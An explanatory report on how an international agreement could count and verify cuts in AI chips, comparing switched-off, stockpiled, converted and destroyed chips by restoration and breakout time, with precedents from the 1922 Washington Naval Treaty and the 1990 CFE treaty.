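# Stored or Destroyed AI Chips: How to Count and Verify Cuts in AI Compute

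## What counts as a cut in AI compute, and what makes it reversible?

AI compute is the computing power available for building and running artificial intelligence systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips, so governments that wanted to slow AI development could agree to hold or use fewer of them. No such agreement is known to exist. Governments negotiating one would have to settle what counts as a cut, because a country can take chips out of use in several ways, some far easier to reverse than others.

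Suppose two countries each own 100,000 AI chips of the same model, and each announces a 50% cut. The first switches off 50,000 chips and leaves them in place. The second shreds 50,000. A treaty that counted only running chips would count the two cuts as equal. But if the agreement collapsed, the first country could turn its chips back on, while the second would have to buy or make 50,000 new ones.

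Cuts in AI compute came somewhat closer to practical politics in 2026, but remained a distant prospect. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to pace the development of its most capable ("frontier") models. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown within days, on the ground that America must stay ahead of China, and that Amodei himself conceded that a verifiable US-China limit might be out of reach. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI. A new dialogue between the two governments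 covers testing methods, human control and a channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting the US Treasury Secretary said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Washington also tightened China's access to advanced chips that week. As of 21 November 2026, none of the reported results limited the compute that either country holds. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December.

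### Chips and the units for counting them

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. The usual point of reference is the H100, made by the US company Nvidia. A server is a computer that holds several such chips, often eight, and a data centre is the building that supplies the servers with electricity, cooling and network links. Training sets a model's internal numbers by passing large amounts of data through it. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Most chips that can do inference can also do training, according to the *Summary* of verification research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence. A country therefore can't exempt chips from an agreement just by calling them "inference chips".

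The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run's size is its total FLOP, and a chip's speed is its FLOP per second. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real runs fall well short of that peak. At an assumed 40% of peak, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day.

Training a frontier model takes far more computation than one chip can do in a reasonable time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. On the assumption above, a single H100 would need more than 300 years for that run, and 1,300 of them would need about three months. A run of 10^26 FLOP, twenty-five times larger, would occupy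 32,000 H100s for three months. The chips must also exchange results constantly while they work, so developers put them close together and join them with very fast links. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls a training cluster of thousands of advanced chips a physical industrial installation, with the power, networking and cooling to match. Limits on chips look feasible because frontier training needs thousands of these expensive, specialised objects, which are harder to hide than software.

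MIRI favours counting chips over data centres because many data centres train no AI, and because the chip supply chain has narrow bottlenecks that make it easier to control. But chips differ greatly in speed, so a plain count doesn't measure compute well. US export rules deal with this through total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. At 8 bits it performs about twice as many operations per second, so its TPP is about the same. Its predecessor, the A100, performs 312 trillion at 16 bits, for a TPP of about 5,000.

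An A100 has about 32% of the computing speed of an H100. Researchers use ratios like this to express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing speed. The choice of unit affects how large a cut appears. A country with equal numbers of A100s and H100s could shred every A100 and truthfully announce that it had destroyed half its chips, but it would have lost only 24% of its computing speed. H100-equivalents leave out memory and the links between chips, which also affect how well a stock of chips can train a large model.

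### What can happen to a chip

A chip can be in several conditions between full use and destruction, and "cut" could refer to nearly any of them. The table describes these conditions for chips in an ordinary data centre.

| State | What has physically changed | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Nothing | Nothing |
| Idle | Nothing; the chip has power but no work | A software command |
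| Switched off in place | No power; servers, cables and cooling stay where they were | Power, a restart, and repair of whatever fails |
| Mothballed | No power, plus measures against decay, such as drained coolant and dry air | Reversal of those measures, then testing and a restart |
| Stockpiled | Chips in storage, uninstalled, either new or removed from service | Transport, installation, and a site with enough power, cooling and network capacity |
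| Converted | Altered hardware that can do permitted work but not prohibited work | Reversal of the alteration, where that is possible; otherwise new chips |
| Destroyed | Broken chips with no reusable main parts | New chips |

A country that mothballs or stockpiles its chips still owns as many as before, but it needs time to bring them back into use. How much time depends largely on things other than the chips. Crated chips next to an empty data hall with a live power connection may return to service sooner than mothballed servers at a site whose electricity now goes to a steelworks. The order of the table is therefore only a rough guide to how lasting each cut is.

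Conversion is the hardest of these states to classify. An "inference-only" chip would run finished models but be impractical for training new ones, and some chips on the market already specialise in inference. MIRI thinks that these would probably train models badly, if at all, but that a determined state might use them anyway; a dependable version would need a design that deliberately prevents training. That approach applies to new chips, and altering an existing H100 to the same standard would probably be harder. For instance, an owner could remove the fast links between chips that large training runs depend on, but whoever removed them could put them back.

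In this report, a chip counts as destroyed only if neither it nor its main parts can work again. Smashing a server is not enough if its processors survive, because a technician could mount them on new boards.

### Reversibility as a matter of degree

Diplomats have dealt with a similar problem over nuclear weapons for some thirty years. The principle of irreversibility grew out of US arms talks with the Soviet Union and then Russia, and the two sides later applied it to fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that make a bomb explode), according to VCDNP's *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (2025), a study from a Vienna research centre. In 2000 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) agreed at their review conference that the principle should apply to nuclear disarmament and related arms control. In 2010 they committed to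 applying it, along with verifiability and transparency, to all their treaty obligations. Their action plan that year covered both "deployed and non-deployed" weapons, according to DFAT's *2010 NPT Review Conference 64-point Action Plan* (2010), the Australian foreign ministry's copy of the text.

Norway and the United Kingdom's *Irreversibility in the context of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2021), a working paper for a later review conference, found no common definition of irreversibility and very few national reports with any detail on how governments applied the principle. It did find some views on what falls short, including the non-aligned members' 2015 argument that reductions in deployments and operational status "cannot substitute for irreversible cuts". Switching off a chip is a reduction in operational status, so by that standard the first of the two invented countries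 has not made an irreversible cut.

The most useful definition of irreversibility comes from *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011), a study for the London verification group VERTIC. It proposes a scale based on how difficult and costly a step is to undo. No disarmament is irreversible in the dictionary sense of being impossible to undo, the study points out, because a state with the materials, the industry and the knowledge can always rearm. At the high end of the scale, a state has given up its warheads, its fissile material and the plants that produce that material. Rearming from there would be expensive and slow, and other states would probably notice.

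Cuts in chips can be judged on the same scale, by how long they take to undo, how much that costs, and how visible the work is to outsiders. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that rate, the country that shredded its chips would spend roughly $1.6 billion to replace them, and it would have to place very large orders in an industry with few suppliers. The country that switched its chips off would pay for electricity and repairs, and a rise in power use might be the only outward sign. A cut that ranks high on one measure needn't rank high on the others, and the difference can matter. A rich government in a hurry might be deterred by a long wait for delivery but not by a cost of a billion dollars.

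Cliff and colleagues insist on separating verification from irreversibility, and the distinction applies well to AI chips. A seal on a storeroom door can reveal that someone has opened it, and the fear of discovery may deter people from trying, but the seal doesn't make the chips inside any slower to reinstall.

Norway and the United Kingdom draw another distinction that matters even more for chips, between removing existing weapons or materials and restricting the capacity to make new ones. If the country with the shredder has another 50,000 chips on order, its cut lasts only until they arrive. Destroying chips reduces compute only for as long as something prevents the country from replacing them. Even if production stopped everywhere, engineers would still know how to design chips, and VCDNP makes the same point about knowledge of nuclear weapons. Destroying chips also leaves AI models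 that developers have already trained intact.

A cut that is easier to reverse may sometimes be the better one. Cliff and colleagues report the writer Jonathan Schell's argument that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons would keep the peace in a disarmed world, because any state tempted to cheat would expect others to follow quickly. States may also be more willing to give up something they can get back. Against this, Cliff and colleagues cite the US National Academy of Sciences, which warned that permitted preparations for rearming would give cover to forbidden ones and that states might race each other to rearm in a crisis. Both arguments depend on how quickly a state could reverse its cuts.

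### Restoration time and breakout time

There are two ways to measure that speed. Restoration time runs from the decision to bring equipment back until it is working at scale. Breakout time runs from the decision to break an agreement until the prohibited result exists, such as a finished training run. Nuclear diplomacy has used both. Cliff and colleagues note that the disablement work at North Korea's Yongbyon site aimed to keep facilities from restarting for around a year, which is a restoration time. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for a breakout time of at least a year, counted until the country had enough material for a bomb.

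For chips the two can come apart by a surprising amount, because a cheat can also use the chips that it was allowed to keep. Return to the invented countries, treat their chips as H100s, and suppose that the prohibited result is a run of 10^26 FLOP. On the earlier assumption of 40% of peak speed, this takes about 2.9 million chip-days (one chip working for one day). The country that shredded half its stock can put its remaining 50,000 chips to work at once and finish in 58 days. The country that switched half its stock off also starts at once with 50,000, and adds the rest after a restoration time of R days. It finishes after T days, where

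50,000 × T + 50,000 × (T − R) = 2.9 million

which gives T = 29 + R/2, as long as R is below 58. If restoration takes 10 days, breakout takes 34. If restoration takes 58 days or more, the dormant chips arrive too late to help with this run and the two countries are level. (The sum lets a run absorb new chips halfway through and allows no time for preparation, so real breakout times would be longer.)

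After a 50% cut, the breakout time is 34 days if the chips are switched off and 58 days if they are destroyed, so destroying $1.6 billion of hardware adds only 24 days. After a 90% cut, a country that destroyed its chips has 10,000 left and needs about 290 days. A country that switched them off, with the same restoration time of 10 days, needs 38. Reversibility therefore matters more as the cut gets deeper, and going from a 50% cut to a 90% cut adds only four days of delay if the chips are just switched off.

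A breakout time of 34, 58 or 290 days is long enough for other governments only if it exceeds the time inspectors take to notice a breach plus the time it takes to respond. Daley argues that a system gives information but no warning if it detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

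## How fast could the compute come back after storage or destruction?

Those calculations assumed that restoration takes ten days. It could take a few days or a couple of years, depending on what a country has done with its chips. The chips themselves account for little of the difference, because most of the wait is for power, cooling and buildings.

### Restarting chips that are still in place

A data centre with 100,000 H100s that its owner switched off two years ago would first need electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a whole data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, so the site would need about 140 megawatts. If the utility has kept this capacity free, engineers can inspect the transformers and switchgear and have them running again within days. If the utility has promised it to another customer, the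 owner has to get it back before the data centre can restart.

Cooling is next, because a server under full load overheats within minutes without it. Many large AI sites pump liquid through metal plates that sit on the chips. A crew has to refill any drained loops, flush out debris, check for leaks, and restart the pumps and chillers.

The racks (the frames that hold the servers) are already in position, so staff only need to check cables and power supplies. The network takes more care, because a large training run goes only as fast as its slowest link. Technicians have to find the few bad cables and switches among many thousands. They also have to make sure that versions of the firmware (the low-level software that starts each component) match across the site, and renew any security certificates that expired during the shutdown. Then they test each server at full load, then groups of servers,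 then the whole cluster.

Some parts will fail, but failures would seriously delay a restart only if they were very common or hit something the whole site shares, such as a main transformer, which can take many months to replace. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the chips don't start and that the failures are random. With eight chips to a server, about 15% of the servers would contain at least one dead chip. The owner could still begin with the other 85%, on which a run that would normally take 100 days would take about 118. Meanwhile, technicians could combine working chips from the broken servers and bring nearly 98% of the fleet back into use.

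The closest documented case is a new installation. xAI began training on its Colossus cluster in Memphis 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to Nvidia, which supplied the chips and had an incentive to advertise the speed. Restarting a switched-off site could be faster, because the 19 days included moving in and cabling racks that such a site already has in place. It could also be slower, because Colossus's parts were new and training can begin before every rack is running. For a switched-off site that still has its power supply and staff, a few days to about three weeks seems a fair estimate, with the low end more likely after a short shutdown.

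### Bringing chips back from a warehouse

Stockpiled chips also need to be transported and installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that CoreWeave, a US company that rents out AI computing, said in May 2025 that its hardware started earning income about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 that it did so "within weeks". The article assumes that chips worldwide come into use one or two quarters after they are sold. On that assumption, about 4 to 8 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 weren't running yet.

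The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so the industry took delivery of about 13 million H100-equivalents in twelve months, or more than a million a month. The crews and equipment to install a million in a few months therefore exist, but they are spread over many countries, and a government in open breach of an agreement might not be able to hire them. An old stockpile would also take more work to install than the same compute in newer chips. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so installing a million H100s means unpacking and connecting more than twice as many chips as installing the same compute in TPUv7s.

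Without a ready site, the chips can sit for much longer. In late 2025 a lack of ready sites held up both Microsoft and CoreWeave, although they had money, customers and a strong motive to hurry. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast that he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as TechRadar reported. He lacked electricity and "warm shells", meaning buildings ready to receive the equipment. Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025) suggests that this may explain why Microsoft had slowed its data-centre construction earlier in the year. CoreWeave lowered its 2025 revenue forecast slightly that autumn because an outside developer was late with a data centre, according to Fortune (2025).

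Colossus shows how fast the work can go. Nvidia says that it and xAI built the facility and the computer in 122 days, and that systems of this size usually take "many months to years". Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a supplier's blog post, notes that the cluster went into a former appliance factory, so the builders didn't start from bare ground. The same post says that xAI then doubled the site to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. Epoch AI dates the two sizes to early September 2024 and mid-February 2025, five and a half months apart. The 92 days may cover only installation, whereas restoration time should run until the machines are working.

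Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A million H100s would need about 1.4 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI, New Carlisle, a campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion. A government could hardly build another campus of that size secretly in a few months.

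Stored chips might not need new data centers to run again. A country that moves 90% of its chips into a warehouse still has the halls they came from, with their grid connections and cooling plant, unless the owners dismantle those halls or give the electricity to somebody else.

| Starting point | Nearest documented case | Rough restoration time |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off in place, power still available | Colossus: 19 days from first rack to first training, installation included | A few days to three weeks |
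| Stockpiled, with a ready site | CoreWeave: about three months from delivery to income, later weeks | Three weeks to three months |
| Stockpiled, with a building but no power or cooling in it | Colossus: 122 days | Four months to a year |
| Stockpiled, with no building | Largest new data centres: under two years from empty land | One to two years |

The right-hand column is inferred from new installations, because there is no known record of a restart at anything like this scale after years of storage. Large AI clusters are recent and demand for chips has been strong, so companies have had little reason to store a fleet for years. The share of servers that would fail after five years in a warehouse is a guess, and so is the time engineers would need to get the ageing machines to train one model together. A government could learn a good deal about both by storing a few thousand chips and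 restarting some of them each year.

### What ages in storage

A chip barely degrades in storage, because most of its wear comes from electric current and from repeated heating and cooling, which stop when the power is off. The parts around the chip are less durable.

Moisture seeps into plastic casings and circuit boards and corrodes metal contacts. It can also crack a component during sudden heating, such as soldering, so manufacturers ship sensitive parts in sealed bags with a drying agent. Equipment moved from a cold warehouse into a warm hall may collect condensation, so it has to warm up before anyone switches it on.

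Coolant left in the pipes gradually loses the additives that hold back corrosion and bacteria, and the residue can block the narrow channels in the plates on the chips. Draining the loops prevents this if the crew also dries them. Batteries also run down in storage. The small cell that keeps a server's clock costs almost nothing to replace, but the large batteries that carry a data centre through a power cut deteriorate if nobody charges them, and replacing them across a whole site requires a large order. Electrical connectors tarnish and optical ones gather dust. Each is easy to clean, but technicians would have to clean tens of thousands of them one at a time.

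A country that mothballed its chips carefully and kept spares would probably lose few of them over several years, but it might lose many more if it simply cut the power and locked the building. Careful preservation therefore makes the cut in compute easier to reverse, which is a drawback for anyone who wants it to last. Neglect slowly destroys stored chips, but nobody has measured how fast.

### What goes out of date

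Chips in storage also fall behind newer chips. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so after three years the same money buys about 2.2 times as much computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell generation has largely displaced the H100 and the closely related H200. In Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia, older generations tend to make up less than half of total computing power about four years after their introduction. Fortune (2026) reports investor fears that newer chips could quickly reduce the value of those that make up most of CoreWeave's $46.7 billion of property and equipment. CoreWeave responds that customers will keep paying to run finished models on the older chips.

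Storing chips for a few years may be nearly equivalent to destroying them commercially, but for an arms agreement it mostly isn't. An H100 taken out of storage in 2031 will still perform about 10^15 operations per second if it works at all. If the agreement prohibits training runs above a fixed size, the old chip can contribute as much to a violation as it ever could, though it will use more electricity per operation than a newer one. Stored chips become a smaller share of total compute only if the running stock keeps growing, so an agreement that stopped this growth would also stop them from becoming obsolete.

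### How restoration compares with a training run

Large fleets finish training runs quickly, so restoration can make up most of the breakout time. Suppose a country has 1 million H100-equivalents, each again running at 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and the prohibited run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at about that size and lists it as the largest known run, but it has limited data on the leading companies' models since early 2025.

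1,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second

5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^20) = 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days

With 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same run takes ten times as long, about 145 days. If the whole million were in storage and took 90 days to bring back, the breakout time would be about 105 days.

A 90% cut is a more realistic case. The country keeps 100,000 chips running and stores 900,000, which all return R days after it decides to cheat. By the same reasoning as for the 50% cut, the run takes 14.5 + 0.9 × R days, as long as R is below 145. A restoration time of 10 days gives a breakout time of 23 days, and a restoration time of 90 days gives 95. In the 90-day case, the chips that kept running have done more than half of the work by the time the others return, and the full million runs for less than six days. If restoration takes 145 days or more, storage gives as much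 warning of this particular run as destruction would. Restoration could well take that long for chips without a building, but not for chips in a hall that still has power.

The formula overstates how much warning storage gives, because developers can use the returned chips before the last ones arrive. Suppose the 900,000 chips come back steadily over 90 days, at 10,000 a day, and each joins the run on arrival. The run then finishes on day 45, when half of the stored chips are still in crates. Developers save the state of a run at intervals and can resume it on more machines, but each change takes some time, so 45 days is a lower limit. Still, inspectors who assumed a 90-day restoration and calculated 95 days of warning could be overestimating the warning by a factor of two.

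Training time also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Epoch AI measures H100-equivalents in 8-bit operations, partly because it understands that major AI developers now widely use 8-bit formats in training. If a run used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, at twice the 16-bit speed, and still reached 40% of peak, the million chips would finish it in a little over seven days, and restoration would take up almost all of the breakout time.

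### Replacing destroyed chips

If factories keep running, the time needed to replace destroyed chips depends on how fast output grows, and estimates of that growth have fallen slightly. Epoch AI's January 2026 figures show that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its October 2026 count shows that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and its *Data Insights* for November 2026 put growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold over a year. The October figure measures additions, not the total stock, but if additions keep growing by a constant factor, the stock eventually grows by about the same factor.

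Suppose that the world destroys 90% of its AI chips and the factories carry on as if nothing had happened. With growth of 3.3-fold a year, production over t years adds 3.3^t − 1 times the stock that existed before the cut. The destroyed chips are replaced when

3.3^t − 1 = 0.9, so t = ln 1.9 ÷ ln 3.3 = 0.54 years, or about 6.5 months.

If nine in ten chips were destroyed but production continued, compute growing 2.5-fold a year would return to its pre-cut level in 8.4 months. It would still be below the level it would have reached without the cut, and installing newly delivered chips would add some weeks or months. Even destruction, the most drastic physical measure available, would therefore keep compute below its pre-cut level for well under a year if production were left alone.

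The result depends heavily on that condition. With 2.5-fold growth, factories on the day of the cut are producing at a rate of about 92% of the existing stock per year. The table shows how long replacement takes if production then slows.

| World production after a 90% cut | Time to replace the destroyed chips |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | About 8 months |
| Stays at the rate on the day of the cut | About 12 months |
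| Falls to half that rate | About 2 years |
| Falls to a tenth of that rate | About 10 years |

Smaller quantities could be replaced even faster. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, Broadcom alone would need six or seven weeks to replace the million H100-equivalents in the example above.

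These figures are for the whole world, and no single country can count on its share. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues for a halt to superintelligence research, describes a narrow supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that print their finest features. Two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need. A country with good access to these companies could replace its losses within months, while a country under export controls might wait for years. China makes its own AI chips, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. If the United States and China each shredded 90% of their chips and left trade rules and factories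 unchanged, their cuts would probably be very unequal two years later.

### If the supply chain goes too

Recovery would take much longer if the factories also closed for good. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned both the existing chips and the chip supply chain, a country might need "a decade or more" to build the AI infrastructure for a violation. They give this estimate in answering an objection to their own draft treaty, under which chips would still exist under supervision and the breakout time would be much shorter.

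They give no breakdown of the decade. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that a new chip factory typically takes three to five years to build, which assumes that the builder can buy the machines to put inside it. If the makers of lithography machines had closed as well, someone would first have to recreate those machines, including their lenses, lasers and other specialised parts, and then the factory, the memory production, and finally the data centres. Done one after another, these steps could well take ten years. Some of them could overlap, though, and a government that treated the project as a wartime emergency would have surviving engineers and documents to work from. The decade is best read as an informed judgement about an extreme case.

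Milder versions would cause shorter delays. If a country destroyed its chips but preserved the factories, it would probably have to wait a year or two before new chips were running. It would need to gather staff and materials, spend a few months putting the first wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) through the plant, and then package and install the chips. The treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It similarly argue for stricter limits on trade in chip-making equipment than on trade in chips, because a chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a factory can make new ones for many.

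The estimate could also shrink over time, because it assumes that advanced chips need enormous factories. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, raises the possibility of a manufacturing method that doesn't need them, but calls it speculative. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that secret factories can't make frontier AI chips today and probably won't be able to for some years. They add that this could change if dangerous AI came to need less computing power, because simpler factories would then be enough.

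### What better algorithms do for the remaining chips

The amount of computation needed for a given level of AI has been falling. Researchers find better model designs, data and training methods, which let the same chips achieve more. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Ho and others, which estimated that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. The study put the halving time at about eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, so the requirement could be falling by anything from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

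A country that destroyed 90% of its million H100-equivalents would have 100,000 left. Today it would need 145 days to match the result of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run. With threefold progress each year, it would need 48 days a year from now and 16 days in two years. After about 2.1 years, the 100,000 chips could do what the full million could do at the start, so progress would have offset the cut even if no one made or restored any chips. This would take nearly four years at the slow end of the interval and about 17 months at the fast end.

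Averages also hide sudden jumps. Ho and his co-authors estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the required operations 7.2-fold. Another discovery of that size would reduce the 145 days to 20. Scher and colleagues worry more about such jumps than about the steady trend, because the parties to an agreement could anticipate steady erosion and adjust their limits, whereas a jump could come with little warning.

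The price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. These figures cover the use of finished models and reflect cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms, so they don't measure training efficiency. The trend still matters, because a country that keeps 10% of its chips and all of its trained models may soon be able to run as much AI as it did before the cut.

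It is unclear whether the training trend would continue under an agreement. Researchers test new methods on large numbers of chips, so a deep cut should slow them down. Scher and colleagues also want to slow the trend by restricting the research itself. But they point out that AI systems able to automate AI research could speed up the search for more efficient algorithms and make up for limits on hardware.

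Better algorithms let a country achieve more while staying below an agreement's compute limit, or with too few chips to attract attention. They don't shorten a run of a given size, so if an agreement prohibits runs above 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 100,000 chips still need 145 days to break it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become harder as algorithms improve, since more and more actors would own enough computing power for a violation. *The Closing Window* adds that chips outside any tracking system make the problem worse, because each gain in efficiency applies to them too.

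Scher and colleagues hope to gain a decade by closing the supply chain, but algorithmic progress could erode that gain too. If algorithms improved threefold a year for ten years, the computation needed for a given capability would fall about 59,000-fold. A result that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today would then take a single H100 about eight months. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, and the trend may well end much sooner. But even with a smaller improvement, ten years without new chips would provide a good deal less than ten years of safety, unless the agreement also slowed algorithmic progress.

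## How have arms treaties counted stored weapons?

A crated H100 chip does no computing, but it could be running again within weeks. A treaty could count it as a whole chip, as a fraction of one, or not at all. No one has had to make this choice for an AI agreement, but diplomats have made it for battleships, tanks, warheads and missile launchers, and they settled on a different rule each time. Three of the four resulting treaties led to disputes about equipment that one side had moved, stored or altered rather than destroyed.

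### The Washington Naval Treaty (1922)

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to limit capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), which were few enough to list by name. The official British text, His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), lists 22 that the British Empire could keep, 18 for the United States, and 10 each for Japan, France and Italy. The United States, the British Empire and Japan had to dispose of all their others, including those under construction.

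A battleship laid up in harbour with cold boilers and a skeleton crew counted as much against its owner's allowance as one at sea, so no country could keep extra ships in reserve. Under a similar rule, the invented country that switched off 50,000 of its 100,000 chips would still be counted as holding 100,000.

Owners had to scrap each condemned ship in two stages. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, they had to make it incapable of further warlike service. This meant removing or destroying its guns, ammunition, torpedoes, range-finders, radio and the revolving parts of its turrets, and taking out either the main engines or the conning tower and side armour. Within eighteen months they had to finish scrapping the ship, normally by sinking it permanently or breaking it up. Breaking up meant destroying or removing all machinery, boilers and armour, and all deck, side and bottom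 plating.

The six-month deadline gave the other navies most of what they wanted long before the shipbreakers had finished. A hull without guns or turrets can't return to service quickly, because heavy naval guns take a long time to make.

Other clauses limited what countries could do with old warships. They couldn't sell or give warships to a foreign navy. A country replacing an old battleship had to disable it within six months of completing the new one and scrap it within eighteen. If the new ship was late, the country still had to start disabling the old one within four years of laying the new keel, so it couldn't keep both by delaying completion. Article XIII banned converting a condemned ship back into a warship. A party at war could suspend most of its treaty obligations, but it still had to obey this ban.

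The treaty also limited replacement, the weak point of destroying chips described in the previous section. With a few listed exceptions, it barred its members from laying down new capital ships for ten years from November 1921. The American scrapping list had 28 ships, 13 of them unfinished. The unfinished ships were probably the greater sacrifice, because most of the other 15 were old and due for retirement soon.

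The treaty let some condemned ships survive. Each country could keep one as a target, France and Italy could each keep two for training from 1931, and six old American, British and Japanese ships could stay afloat for non-combatant purposes. Each country could also turn two condemned ships into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons "in order to effect economy". The US Navy converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, all of which are listed in the treaty's scrapping tables.

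In 1922 carriers played a minor role, and the treaty classed the existing ones as experimental. By 1941 they were the most important ships in the American and Japanese fleets, and the converted carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga* took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. A use that looks harmless when negotiators permit it may not stay harmless, so negotiators should probably consider this precedent before exempting converted chips on the grounds that they only do inference.

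Conversion for training was also reversible. The London treaty of 1930 kept the two-stage rule for further battleships, with longer deadlines of eighteen and thirty months, and let some survive as training ships, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Japan kept the battleship *Hiei* this way, without its side armour, one of its four main turrets and most of its boilers. Japan began to rebuild it as the naval treaties lapsed at the end of 1936, and it was back with the fleet by 1940. Restoring it took roughly three years, but if the treaty had made Japan scrap the hull, it would have had to build a new battleship from nothing.

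The disputes that ended the Washington system were over each country's share of tonnage, not over scrapping. When France ratified the treaty, it declared that the tonnage ratios didn't reflect the importance of each country's maritime interests and couldn't be extended to other kinds of ship. Japan wanted parity with Britain and the United States. It gave notice in December 1934 that it was ending the treaty, which expired two years later.

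### The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990)

Towards the end of the Cold War, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact agreed to limit their non-nuclear forces in Europe. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) had 22 members and covered the land between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Unlike the naval treaty, it counted stored equipment as a separate category. Each alliance had a limit on everything it owned in the area and a lower limit on what its active units held. The first, second and last columns of figures in the table come from the treaty text posted by the Federation of American Scientists; the third is the difference between the first two.

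| Equipment, per alliance | Total limit | Limit in active units | In storage, if the total is full | Most that may be out of storage on notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | At least 3,500 | 550 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | At least 2,700 | 1,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 | At least 3,000 | 300 |

Combat aircraft and attack helicopters had only a total limit, so for them storage made no difference at all.

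A tank counted as stored only if it was in a "designated permanent storage site". The site needed a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high, with no more than three gates for equipment. It couldn't contain firing ranges, training areas or, in general, active units, and only guards, operators and maintenance staff could be inside. The owner had to give every other member the site's coordinates and the number of each type of equipment there. Anything stored elsewhere counted as active. To have equipment counted as stored, an owner therefore had to make it easy to check. Chips switched off but left in a working data hall would fail this test, because only a power switch would separate them from chips in use.

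Members had to give at least 42 days' notice before removing equipment from storage, stating the numbers, dates, destination and purpose. They had to return it within another 42 days, unless it had gone to a factory for rebuilding. For routine maintenance, they could remove up to a tenth of each category at a site, or up to ten items if that was fewer, without giving notice.

The notice period removes the innocent explanations for an unannounced move. If a satellite photographs 800 tanks leaving a storage site without notice, other governments don't have to wonder whether it is an exercise. The notice period doesn't slow down a government that has decided to cheat, because such a government won't give notice.

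Stored equipment still counted towards the total limit, so a member above that limit had to get rid of some. Members could destroy tanks and armoured vehicles, convert them to non-military use, put them on static display or use them as ground targets. They could also destroy artillery or put it on static display, but they could not convert it, and they could use only self-propelled guns as targets. Each member had to complete 25% of its reductions within 16 months, 60% within 28 months and all of them within 40 months. Members could not refuse to let inspectors watch the reductions, and inspectors could check converted vehicles for two years after the reduction period.

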